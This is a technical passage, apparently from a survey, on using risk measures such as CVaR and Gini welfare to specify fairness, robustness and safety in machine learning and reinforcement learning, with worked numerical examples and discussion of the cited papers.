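- **Convexity** and positive homogeneity together give subadditivity, which stops anyone from hiding harm by dividing up the population. Suppose two people in ten lose 20 each, so VaR at $\alpha = 0.15$ is 20. If one auditor counts only the first five people's losses and another counts only the other five's, and each half contains one of the victims, both auditors get a VaR of 0.
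- **Positive homogeneity**, the change-of-units axiom, is the only one of the seven that Williamson and Menon would relax. They consider it desirable but not essential.
- **Monotonicity** means that the score can't rise if no group's loss rises.
- **Lower semicontinuity** is a technical condition that prevents problems with limits.
- **Translation invariance** means that adding the same loss to every group doesn't change the unfairness. A gap between losses of 1 and 2 therefore counts as much as a gap between 101 and 102.
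- **Aversity** means that the score is above the average loss unless all groups have the same loss. This rules out the plain average.
- **Law invariance** means that the score depends on how large the groups are and how much they lose, but not on which group is which.

Law invariance is the most debatable of these, since a designer may want to favour a group that has suffered discrimination in the past. Williamson and Menon address this by changing the weights of the groups. The weights affect the measured risk even when the designer has no such aim. For example, if one group contains 90% of people and has an average loss of 1, and the other has an average loss of 6, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 2 when the groups are weighted by size and 6 when they are weighted equally.

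CVaR satisfies all seven axioms for any $\alpha$ below 1. Williamson and Menon connect its cautious extreme, the loss of the worst-off group, to John Rawls's maximin principle, and its other extreme, the average loss, to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation does not satisfy all seven axioms, because it can violate monotonicity, as in Royset's example. It is convex, although Williamson and Menon say it is not.

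A designer can also apply risk measures at two levels. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) computes a risk for each component of the classification error, then aggregates those risks. One of its aggregates adds a penalty for deviation from the average risk, and another mixes the average with CVaR.

### An experiment with two groups

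Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on an artificial dataset and on Adult, a standard benchmark, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear classifiers at nine levels from $\alpha = 0.9$ down to 0.1 (their notation reverses the scale) and repeated this on 100 random splits. Their fairness criterion was equality of opportunity, measured by the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that the classifier accepts. As $\alpha$ fell, the gap narrowed and accuracy dropped. On the one split where they compared methods, CVaR did about as well as an existing method for fair classification.

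The training objective concerned only average losses, so the narrower gap in acceptance was a by-product. The experiment also provides little evidence about intermediate levels of caution, because five of the nine levels set the same objective. The optimised formula weights the two groups equally, which makes CVaR equal to the worse group's loss at every $\alpha$ up to 0.5.

### Gini welfare is a spectral risk measure

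In reinforcement learning, a similar formula came from welfare economics. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a separate reward for each of $D$ users. They combine the users' expected returns $v_1, \dots, v_D$ with the generalized Gini welfare function, which they credit to a 1981 paper by Weymark:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^D w_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \cdots \le v_{(D)}.$$

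The weights are positive, add up to 1 and strictly decrease, so the worst-off user gets the largest weight.

This is a spectral risk measure in different notation. Give each user probability $1/D$ and treat $-v_i$ as that user's loss. For $u$ between $(i-1)/D$ and $i/D$, $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ is the $i$-th worst loss, $-v_{(i)}$. Set the weight function $\phi(u)$ to $D w_i$ on that interval. It never increases, and it integrates to 1 because the $w_i$ add up to 1. Then

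$$\rho_\phi(-v) = \sum_{i=1}^D \frac{1}{D}\, D w_i\,\big(-v_{(i)}\big) = -\mathrm{GGF}_w(v),$$

so maximising Gini welfare is the same as minimising a spectral risk over equally weighted people.

Gini welfare approaches the average return as the weights approach $1/D$ each, and the return of the worst-off user as $w_1$ approaches 1. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, it becomes leximin, which compares the worst-off users and uses the second-worst only to break ties. CVaR at $\alpha = k/D$ gives weight $1/k$ to each of the $k$ worst-off users and zero to the rest, so its weights don't strictly decrease.

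### The transfer principle

Siddique and colleagues chose Gini welfare partly because it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. If one person has more than another, moving some of the difference from the richer to the poorer is an improvement, provided that the amount moved is smaller than the gap. For example, take four people with returns of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and Gini weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

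| Returns | Mean | Lowest | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 (1 moved from the 8 to the 2) | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 2, 4, 7, 7 (1 moved from the 8 to the 6) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.1 |

Higher is better in every column. Neither transfer changes the mean. CVaR rises when money moves from the top half to the bottom half, but not when it moves within either half. Gini welfare rises with both transfers.

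A weaker version of the principle, that a transfer never makes things worse, follows from convexity and law invariance. If the richest and poorest people in the first example swapped places, the list would become 8, 4, 6 and 2, and its score would stay the same by law invariance. The first transfer gives the same result as mixing five sixths of the original list with one sixth of the swapped list, so the first person has $(5 \times 2 + 8)/6 = 3$ and the last has $(5 \times 8 + 2)/6 = 7$. By convexity, this mixture can't be riskier than the two lists. The same argument applied to equally likely episodes shows that narrowing the spread of costs without changing their mean can't raise the risk, so aversion to inequality between people and aversion to spread in a gamble are the same mathematical property.

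### Groups that nobody has labelled

CVaR over individuals also protects groups that the designer never identified. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le d$, then every subgroup containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population has an average loss of at most $d$.

The proof uses the dual representation. Let $G$ be a subgroup with share $g \ge \alpha$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of picking person $i$. The average loss in $G$ is the expected loss under altered probabilities $q_i$, which equal $p_i/g$ for members and 0 for everyone else. Because $g \ge \alpha$, no $q_i$ exceeds $p_i/\alpha$, so CVaR's adversary could have chosen these probabilities. CVaR is the highest expected loss the adversary can reach, and therefore

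$$E[Z \mid G] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z).$$

The argument does not depend on how we define $G$, which could be everyone over 70, everyone in three particular postcodes, or everyone with an illness that no one has recorded. Royset points out that risk measures can still make performance more consistent when the law or company policy forbids the use of sensitive data.

Groups smaller than $\alpha$ get a weaker guarantee. If losses can't be negative, the average loss of a group that makes up a share $g < \alpha$ of the population is at most $\alpha/g$ times the CVaR. With a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$, a group with a 5% share could still lose 20 on average.

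A designer who has group labels can limit the tail of losses within each group. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does this with nursery-school application data, bounding CVaR separately for families in easier and harder financial circumstances. This also protects the worst-treated people in a group whose average loss looks acceptable.

The protection can increase errors for everyone else. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, fitted a curve to artificial data in which 80% of the points followed one pattern and 20% followed another. Ordinary least squares mostly fitted the majority. Minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ instead reduced the 95th percentile of the errors from 24.0 to 17.8, but raised the average error from 7.2 to 10.6 and the 80th percentile from 9.7 to 13.9.

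Some of the harm to better-off groups may be unnecessary. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024), which studies models trained on data kept on many separate devices, warns that worst-group objectives can worsen results for low-risk groups without helping anyone. For example, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 6 whether two equal-sized groups have losses of 6 and 1 or 6 and 4, so minimizing it does not favor the first outcome over the second. The paper proposes an objective designed to avoid this. An objective with strictly decreasing Gini weights would also favor losses of 6 and 1.

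### Noise in the worst share

The people with the largest recorded losses may not be disadvantaged. If a bank's records wrongly show that someone defaulted on a loan, a classifier that correctly predicts repayment gets a large loss for that person. Training that concentrates on the largest losses then pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of the records in every group are wrong, and each wrong record has a loss of 10. On correct records, the loss is 4 for a disadvantaged tenth of the population and 1 for everyone else. The worst tenth of cases consists entirely of wrong records, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10. It would still be 10 if the disadvantaged group's loss on correct records rose from 4 to 9. CVaR remains a valid upper bound on the group's average loss, but training to minimize it does not favor policies that reduce the group's loss on correct records.

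One reply is to clean the data first. Laguel and colleagues assume that the outliers have already been removed, so that the remaining extreme cases are relevant. But members of a small minority can look like outliers, and careless cleaning would delete the people whom the method should protect. Increasing $\alpha$ to 0.3 in the example lowers CVaR to 4.9 and brings the disadvantaged group into the tail, but the guarantee then covers only larger groups.

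If group labels exist, averaging within groups before applying CVaR works better. The disadvantaged group then averages 4.6 and everyone else 1.9, so the group stands out again. This requires errors to be about equally common in every group, and it no longer protects groups without labels.

### Learned policies

In their 2020 experiments, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to predict a separate return for each user. In the policy-gradient versions, each update is a weighted sum of the users' gradients, with the largest weight on whichever user is currently doing worst. The tasks were managing sea otters and the abalone they eat (here the "users" are species), controlling traffic lights where four roads meet, and dividing bandwidth among 16 computers. The Gini versions produced more even outcomes than the original algorithms in all three tasks. Average performance was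 worse in the first two, though Siddique and colleagues describe the loss on the traffic task as limited.

The best policy for Gini welfare may have to randomise. If two users want the same slot, always giving it to one of them yields returns of 1 and 0, whereas tossing a coin gives each an expected return of 0.5. The coin toss is fair on average but doesn't ensure fairness in each episode.

Retraining isn't always practical once a policy is in use. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original policy $\pi$ unchanged and adjust its action probabilities as it runs:

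$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,R,a)/\beta\big).$$

Here $R$ lists what each user has received so far, $Q$ is a critic's estimate of how much an action will add to Gini welfare, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the adjustment stronger. The critic needs $R$ because the fair action depends on the past. With two users, for example, the next unit should go to whichever has received less so far. The critic learns from recorded runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in.

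On the species task, the adjusted policies had the most even populations of all the methods, including those trained on Gini welfare from the start. The results were much worse in a task with four crops that regrow at different rates. These are the figures for one of the three algorithms, PPO, averaged over evaluation runs:

| Policy | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
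| Same policy, adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total but left the worst crop near zero. One likely reason is that the critic scores each action assuming the original policy acts afterwards, and that policy harvested almost only one crop. Training on Gini welfare was not reliable either, since it also left the worst crop near zero with the other two algorithms.

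A policy can also be fair without giving up reward. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems in which many participants share limited resources, such as taxi drivers who compete for passengers on one platform. Its fairness measures, such as Gini welfare, are monotone, concave, unchanged when participants swap rewards, and equal to $c$ when everyone receives $c$. The paper proves that if the participants are identical, a policy that treats them symmetrically and maximises the platform's reward plus a multiple of the average participant's reward is also optimal for every such measure.

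The proof starts from any policy and shuffles the participants' roles at random. The platform's reward and the average participant's reward stay the same, but every participant now has the same expected reward. Because the fairness score is concave and symmetric, the shuffle can't lower it. When expected rewards are equal, the score equals their average, so the problem reduces to maximising that average.

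The theorem also simplifies computation, because the planner only has to decide how many taxis in each situation take each action. A random draw then assigns the actions to individual drivers. If the software instead went down a fixed list, the drivers at the top could get the best trips every day. The theorem doesn't cover participants who differ, such as drivers who start in worse areas every day, although many disputes about fairness arise from such differences.

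### Testing fairness across many groups

An auditor who checks every combination of race, sex, age and other attributes soon has too many groups to test. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that the number of independent samples needed to test for the largest gap between any group and the average grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

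They replace the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps. For each group $g$, the gap $\Delta_g$ is the absolute difference between the group's result and the average over groups. The auditor chooses weights $w_g$ for the groups, and the test distinguishes a CVaR of zero from a CVaR of at least $\epsilon$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of samples it needs is at most of order

$$\Big(\sum_g w_g^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2} \le \sqrt{\text{number of groups}}.$$

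With a million equally weighted groups, this is on the order of a thousand instead of a million, ignoring constants. If the auditor can also request two people from any chosen group, the number needed is on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$, regardless of the number of groups.

The saving comes from tolerating large gaps in a few groups. Suppose one of 1,024 equally weighted groups has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have none. The CVaR of the gaps at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 0.005, so a test with $\epsilon = 0.05$ isn't designed to detect that gap. An auditor worried about a particular small group should give it a larger weight or test it separately.

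### People whom a decision doesn't affect

Gini welfare violates an axiom that some writers call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, if a person gets the same amount under two policies, that amount shouldn't affect which policy is better. Economists also call this separability, or independence of unconcerned individuals. Kenneth Arrow's better-known independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different axiom, which concerns the available options rather than the people.

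Take three people and Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One policy gives the first two people 4 and 5, and another gives them 2 and 10. The third person gets the same under both:

| Third person gets | Welfare with 4 and 5 | Welfare with 2 and 10 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4 and 5 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 2 and 10 |

The ranking reverses because the third person's return changes the other two people's positions in the order, and so changes their weights.

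Without separability, a city judging a bus route has to know how well off everyone is, including people who would never use it. Two departments that serve different people also can't plan independently. Someone who thinks fairness is about relative position may accept both consequences, since a person's position depends on how well off everyone else is.

Separability, together with continuity, symmetry and a requirement that any individual gain counts as an improvement, means that welfare must rank policies by a sum $\sum_i u(v_i)$, in which the terms for unaffected people cancel. Tu and colleagues include one family of such sums, which runs from the average through the geometric mean towards the worst-off person. That family is positively homogeneous but, apart from the average, not translation-invariant. Entropic risk also ranks by a sum, and it is translation-invariant but not positively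 homogeneous. Coherence requires both properties, and only the average has both, so a designer can't combine separability and coherence with strict aversion to inequality.

### Equal error rates, procedure and desert

Many definitions of fairness constrain how decisions differ between groups, not how much anyone loses. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of decisions in each group. Equalised odds requires the same distribution in each group among people with the same true outcome, so a bank's approval rate for people who would repay must be the same in every group, and so must its approval rate for people who wouldn't.

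Two groups can have equal average losses and still be treated differently. Suppose each group has 50 people who would repay a loan and 50 who wouldn't. The bank's only errors are refusing ten repayers in the first group and approving ten defaulters in the second. With a loss of 1 per error, both groups average 0.1, so the classifier is perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition, but the bank refuses 20% of repayers in the first group and none in the second. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) likewise describes equal group losses as a weaker requirement than matching distributions, and notes that even equal losses are not very realistic.

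The bank could expose this gap by counting only refusals of people who would repay. But parity would still conflict with monotonicity, because a monotone measure can't prefer refusing 20% of repayers in both groups to refusing 20% in one and none in the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues can test for parity because they apply CVaR to the gaps. Their score can therefore get worse when one group's treatment improves and nobody else's changes.

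Procedural fairness is harder to express. Two benefits offices may refuse the same people the same sums, even though only one gives reasons and hears appeals. A designer could add a loss for being refused a hearing, but would then have to decide how much money would make up for the refusal, and many people would say that no amount would.

A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of losses, not on who deserves them. If one driver speeds and another doesn't, fining the first 100 gives the same distribution of losses as fining the second 100, so the measure scores the two fines the same. Siddique and colleagues' 2020 paper assumes that all users have equal claims. Where claims differ, someone has to decide what each person is owed before measuring losses, for example by counting only the part of a fine that a driver didn't deserve.

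## Combining the three requirements in one specification

The earlier examples mostly varied only the episode, the model or the person. In a city with a fleet of learned delivery robots, all three vary at once. The harm to a resident depends on the day, on which model of the city is true, and on who the resident is. A specification has to reduce this variation to one or a few numbers, and the order in which it summarizes over days, models and residents changes what it requires.

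### Fair on average or fair in each episode

Suppose two people depend on one policy, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1 per episode. The coin policy tosses a coin each episode and gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The even policy always gives both people 0.49.

| Policy | Each person's expected utility | Worst-off person's expected utility | Expected utility of whoever is worst off |
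|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The third column averages over episodes and then takes the worst-off person's result, so the coin policy scores highest. The last column takes the worst-off person's result in each episode and then averages. The coin policy leaves someone with nothing in each episode, so it scores zero. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the first order the scalarization of the expected return, and the second the expectation of the scalarized return.

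The example comes from Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use the geometric mean of the utilities (Nash welfare) instead of the minimum, but the scores are the same. They choose the second order, expected welfare, because the first would count a policy as fair even if it is unfair in every episode. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a patient who goes through a course of treatment once, so a good average over many courses does not help if this one goes badly. But a company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably care about average speed and power use.

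Expected welfare is also the stricter standard. For a concave welfare function $W$ and a list of utilities $U$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[W(U)] \le W(E[U]).$$

A policy with an expected welfare of at least 0.4 therefore also reaches 0.4 if we average the utilities first. The reverse does not always hold, as the coin policy shows.

In their 2026 paper, Siddique and colleagues choose the first order, averaging each person's returns before applying the welfare function. They argue that expected welfare can't ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen's inequality. A better argument for their choice is that expected welfare ignores whether the same person loses every time. Suppose one policy always gives 0.6 to the first person and 0.4 to the second, while another swaps the two amounts each episode. The worst-off person gets 0.4 in every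 episode under both policies. Averaging first gives the worst-off person 0.4 under the fixed policy and 0.5 under the alternating one, so it correctly favours taking turns. Expected welfare also can't distinguish tossing a coin for a single slot from always giving it to the same person, since someone goes without either way.

Siddique and colleagues define welfare by averaging the returns first and then computing Gini welfare, but their method maximises expected welfare, which reverses that order and which they reject. Their critic learns from a reward equal to the change in Gini welfare at each step. These changes add up to the welfare of the episode's final totals, so maximising their expected sum maximises expected welfare. The two orders agree only if the users finish in the same ranking in every episode. When they compute welfare scores on the species task, they follow their definition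 and average the returns first, so training and testing use different standards of fairness.

Neither order guarantees fairness in each episode. Suppose a policy gives both people 1 in half of the episodes, and gives one of them nothing in the rest. Its expected minimum is 0.5, which is higher than the even policy's. A designer who wants fairness in every episode also has to account for risk across episodes, for example by limiting the CVaR of the gap between what the two people receive.

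The choice also affects computation. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even in a deterministic environment. They note that an efficient algorithm exists for maximizing the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

### Three ways to take the tail of a prediction's losses

The same question arises for models that only make predictions. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, distinguish two sources of variation in the loss: patients differ, and each patient's outcome is uncertain. A designer can apply CVaR in three ways:

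- pool the losses of all patients and outcomes, and take the CVaR of the pool
- take the CVaR of each patient's own losses, and average over patients
- take each patient's expected loss, and compute the CVaR across patients or subgroups.

Suppose five patients each have five equally likely outcomes, and $\alpha = 0.2$. Under predictor F, one patient has a loss of 10 in every outcome and the others always have a loss of 0. Under G, every patient has a loss of 10 in one outcome and 0 in the other four. Under H, every patient has a loss of 2 in every outcome.

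| Predictor | Mean | Pooled CVaR | Average of patients' CVaRs | CVaR of patients' expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: one patient always loses 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| G: each patient loses 10 one time in five | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| H: each patient always loses 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each way of applying CVaR gives the same score to a different pair of predictors. The pooled CVaR gives F and G the same score, although F always fails one patient and G spreads the risk across everyone. The average of the patients' CVaRs gives F and H the same score, although F puts all the harm on one person. The CVaR of expected losses gives G and H the same score, although G can hurt anyone badly.

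Löhr and colleagues choose the pooled version because, in their view, safety-critical applications need large errors to be rare across the whole population, wherever the errors come from. They object to averaging the patients' CVaRs because small errors on most patients can offset large errors on a few. Averaging also requires each patient's true distribution of outcomes, and a dataset usually records only one outcome per patient. They associate the CVaR of expected losses with work on fairness, including Williamson and Menon's.

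The pooled CVaR is never below either of the others at the same level. In its dual representation, an adversary may multiply the probability of any combination of patient and outcome by up to 5, which includes changing only the outcome probabilities within each patient or only the mix of patients. A designer can therefore get both of the other guarantees by limiting the pooled CVaR, but this also rejects some policies that would have met both.

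### Uncertain models as a third layer

*A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Qian, Wang and Wen, 2015) treats uncertainty about the model as another layer of risk. An inner risk measure scores a decision under each candidate distribution, and an outer risk measure combines those scores. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate from the data.

The patients in the last table could also represent five candidate models. F would then resemble the drone with a possible design flaw, and G would resemble the drone with ordinary bad luck. An inner mean with an outer CVaR penalises only F, while an inner CVaR with an outer mean penalises only G.

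Qian and colleagues point out that some combinations reduce to a single measure. A mean of means is the mean under a mixture of the models, and a worst case of worst cases is the overall worst case. A CVaR of CVaRs generally doesn't reduce to a single CVaR.

They also study the VaR of the expected loss across models, which bounds that loss at a chosen confidence level. This can be less cautious than fixing a set of plausible models in advance. Suppose there are ten equally likely models and the designer wants 90% confidence. One policy has an expected loss of 20 under model 10 and 2 under the others, while a second has an expected loss of 20 under model 1 and 3 under the others. If the designer excludes model 1 beforehand, the policies' worst expected losses are 20 and 3, so the best achievable bound is 3. VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ drops the worst model separately for each policy and gives a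 bound of 2. As usual with VaR, that bound doesn't depend on how large the loss is under the dropped model.

Later work builds on this framework. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) extends the inner and outer risk measures to MDPs. *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty about the model. It takes a worst case over the shape of the distribution, then applies a risk measure to its uncertain mean and covariance.

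Löhr and colleagues take the worst case over a credal set, the set of distributions that the evidence leaves plausible. In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, but has a better average reward than a safe detour. The planner learns from a fixed dataset with only a few visits to each hazard cell. When the data contained no crashes, a planner that minimised CVaR using the best estimate of the crash probability took the short route. As with the simulator that had no ice, CVaR can't raise a probability of zero. A planner that minimised CVaR over the credal set never crashed, whatever the number of visits.

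The credal set contains every crash probability under which the data are at least a chosen fraction (the cut-off) as likely as under the best estimate. With a cut-off of 0.1 and five visits without a crash, the set includes probabilities up to 37%, because $(1-0.37)^5 \approx 0.1$. After 50 visits without a crash, the limit is 4.5%. The planner therefore becomes less cautious about errors in its model as data accumulate, but remains equally cautious about bad luck. The task is a small grid with a safe detour, so it is limited evidence of how often such a planner would refuse useful actions elsewhere.

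### Caution at every layer

A designer who is cautious about models, episodes and people separately can end up far more cautious than intended. Suppose a person suffers a harm of 1,000 if the model is bad, the episode is bad and the person is among those exposed, and no harm otherwise. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.1, so the mean harm is 1.

| Where CVaR at α = 0.2 applies | Score |
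|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 |
| One layer, with means over the other two | 5 |
| Two layers, with a mean over the third | 25 |
| All three layers in turn | 125 |
| Once, to all combinations pooled | 5 |

A CVaR at level 0.2 can multiply a probability by 5, so three of them can multiply it by 125. A single CVaR would need a level of $0.2^3 = 0.008$ to do the same. Readers who see "the worst fifth" three times in a specification may not realise that it can amount to planning for the worst 0.8%. The same multiplication occurred with the two brakes, where the budget was renewed over time. To keep the combined multiplier at 5, the three levels must multiply to 0.2, so each is about 0.585 if they are equal.

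Risk analysts have long known the problem as compounded conservatism. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, explains that when a risk is the product of several independent inputs, using a high percentile for each input gives an even higher percentile of the risk. For three lognormal inputs with equal spread, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about the 99.8th percentile of the product. The Nuclear Institute, in *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases*, advises that an analysis should be cautious overall but need not be cautious in every element, and warns that too much caution can reduce safety.

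Treating the layers separately can also underestimate risk. *SENTINEL* (2021) compares two ways of estimating the total CVaR of simulated mixtures of 100 normal distributions. The sum of separate estimates for chance and for model uncertainty was too low, especially far into the tail. Nesting one CVaR inside the other gave a closer estimate.

Nesting can even be less cautious than a single pooled CVaR at the same level. Suppose a failure costs 20. Model 1 has probability 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, while model 2 has probability 0.1 and the policy always fails under it. At $\alpha = 0.2$, failures make up 19 of the worst 20 percentage points of episodes, so the pooled CVaR is 19. The nested calculation scores model 1 at 10 and model 2 at 20, and the worst fifth of the models averages 15. Every episode under model 2 is a failure, so the inner CVaR cannot raise that model's score, and the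 reweighting it allows there goes unused. The product of the two levels therefore gives only an upper bound on the caution, and a designer has to compute the actual figure.

### One objective or several constraints

A designer can combine safety, robustness and fairness into one score or set a separate limit on each. Each approach makes different things hard to see for the person who has to approve the specification.

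Mertens and colleagues show what a combined score can hide. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic exposure over a 30-day month. The average dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2). The dose thresholds are 25 a day and 400 a month. Mertens and colleagues trained three policies, one each on the daily doses, the total dose in each month and the average monthly dose, and then a fourth on the product of all three scores.

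The policy trained on each month's total rotated the workers and kept all three workers' doses near the monthly threshold. The combined policy usually gave the most toxic task to the least skilled worker, who received an average dose of 56 a day. Mertens and colleagues suggest that multiplying the scores lets the policy do well on some and neglect another.

Summing each score over the three workers may also contribute to the sacrifice of one worker. In each sum, a safe worker counts for nearly 1, a worker at the threshold for 0.5 and a badly exposed worker for nearly 0. If all three workers are at the threshold on every score, each score is 1.5 and the product of the three scores is about 3.4. If two workers are safe and the third is badly exposed on every score, each score is about 2 and the product is about 8. The objective therefore rewards sacrificing one worker, which is not obvious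 from the description "the product of three safety scores". The experiment used only three seeds and is presented as an illustration.

Separate limits for each worker would have exposed the problem. The second and third workers exceed the daily threshold on the most toxic task, with average doses of 28 and 56, so the first worker would have to do it every day. That would total 525 a month, which is over the monthly threshold. No schedule meets both limits for everyone, although a combined score still returns one. The employer therefore needs more staff or better protection, as Mertens and colleagues also conclude.

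Separate constraints can miss failures that occur together. In the example with a harm of 1,000, suppose the specification limits CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ to 5 over days, over models and over people, each time averaging over the other two. The policy meets all three limits exactly. But if the bad model is true, a tenth of the population will suffer a harm of 1,000 on every bad day. The fairness constraint averages over models, so it doesn't require fairness under the bad one, though an approver who sees that the policy passes all three constraints may assume that it does.

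A constraint also doesn't show how much performance is lost by meeting it. A limit that looks like a plain safety requirement may rule out most of the useful policies, and finding a policy that meets several limits at once can be computationally hard. An approver could ask for the Lagrange multiplier on each constraint, which roughly measures how much performance would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly. For a combined score, the approver could ask for the loss to each group under each model, so that any sacrifice is visible before deployment.

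### What a specification has to fix

Two engineers can agree that a policy should have "a CVaR of at most 2" and still build different systems. To rule that out, they have to write down five things:

1. The random quantity: what counts as cost, over what period, and what varies. This includes the probabilities of the episodes and models and the weights of the people or groups.
2. The order in which the specification combines episodes, models and people, or a statement that it pools them.
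3. The measure for each layer. A plain mean is also a choice, because it lets good cases offset bad ones.
4. The level of each measure, and what the level means. Löhr and colleagues, for instance, write $\tau$ for the share of worst outcomes and $\alpha$ for the plausibility cut-off of the credal set.
5. Whether the result is an objective or a constraint. A constraint needs a limit in stated units, and an objective that combines several aims needs an explicit rate of exchange between them.

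For robots that deliver medicines, let $Z$ be the number of hours by which a resident's delivery is late in a given week. One complete requirement is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{models}}_{0.2}\Big(\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{residents}}_{0.1}\big(E^{\text{weeks}}[Z \mid \text{resident, model}]\big)\Big) \le 2,$$

with equal weights for residents and with each model's probability taken from last year's delivery data. The designer first averages each resident's delay over the weeks, then takes the worst-served tenth of residents under each model, and finally the worst fifth of the models. A resident may still wait ten hours in one week if deliveries are punctual in the others. If the city objects to that, it can replace the expectation over weeks with a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, which raises the largest possible multiplier on any one bad combination from 50 to 250.

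## Why step-by-step planning breaks down

When a specification's objective is an average, most reinforcement learning algorithms find a policy using dynamic programming, which splits a long problem into single steps and solves them from last to first. CVaR and most other risk measures don't split up in the same way, and several published algorithms that seemed to split them this way turned out to be wrong.

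### Dynamic programming and the tower property

A small MDP from Hau and colleagues shows most of the difficulties. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a return of 10. In state 1, action 1 returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while action 2 always returns 0. Because these are returns, higher is better, and CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

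To maximise the average return, dynamic programming begins with the last decision. In state 1, action 1 averages 40 and action 2 averages 0, so the algorithm picks action 1 and records 40 as the value of state 1. State 2 has a value of 10. The average of the two is 25, and no policy does better. For longer problems, the algorithm repeats this calculation at every step $t$ with the Bellman equation:

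$$V_t(s) = \max_a \big\{ r(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s')] \big\},$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $s'$ is the next state.

This works because the overall average return is the average of the averages in each state, $E[R] = E\big[E[R \mid S]\big]$, which is called the tower property of expectation. The algorithm can therefore replace all the possible outcomes in state 1 with the number 40. The average is also monotone, so raising the value of state 1 raises the overall average whatever the value of state 2. This lets the algorithm choose an action in state 1 without considering state 2.

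With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are more than $10^{95}$ ways to assign an action to every state and step, but dynamic programming finds the best one by calculating only 600 action values.

### A plan that changes on arrival

At $\alpha = 0.75$, the better action depends on when we calculate the CVaR:

| When we calculate CVaR | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
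| Before the start | 0 | 3.33 | 2 |
| On arrival in state 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Before the start, a policy that plans to take action 1 has a return of −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst three quarters of these outcomes contain all of the −50s and 10s, plus 100s with total probability 0.05, so the CVaR is $(-10 + 5 + 5)/0.75 = 0$. With action 2, the worst three quarters contain all of the 0s and half of the 10s, so the CVaR is $2.5/0.75 = 3.33$. Once the policy reaches state 1, a return of 10 is no longer possible. The worst three quarters of action 1's outcomes then contain −50s with total probability 0.4 and 100s with total probability 0.35, so the CVaR is $15/0.75 = 20$.

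Each action has the same outcomes in both calculations, but the share of wins included is different. Before the start, the 10s from state 2 fill most of the worst three quarters, so only a sixth of the wins from action 1 are included. On arrival, more than half of those wins are included.

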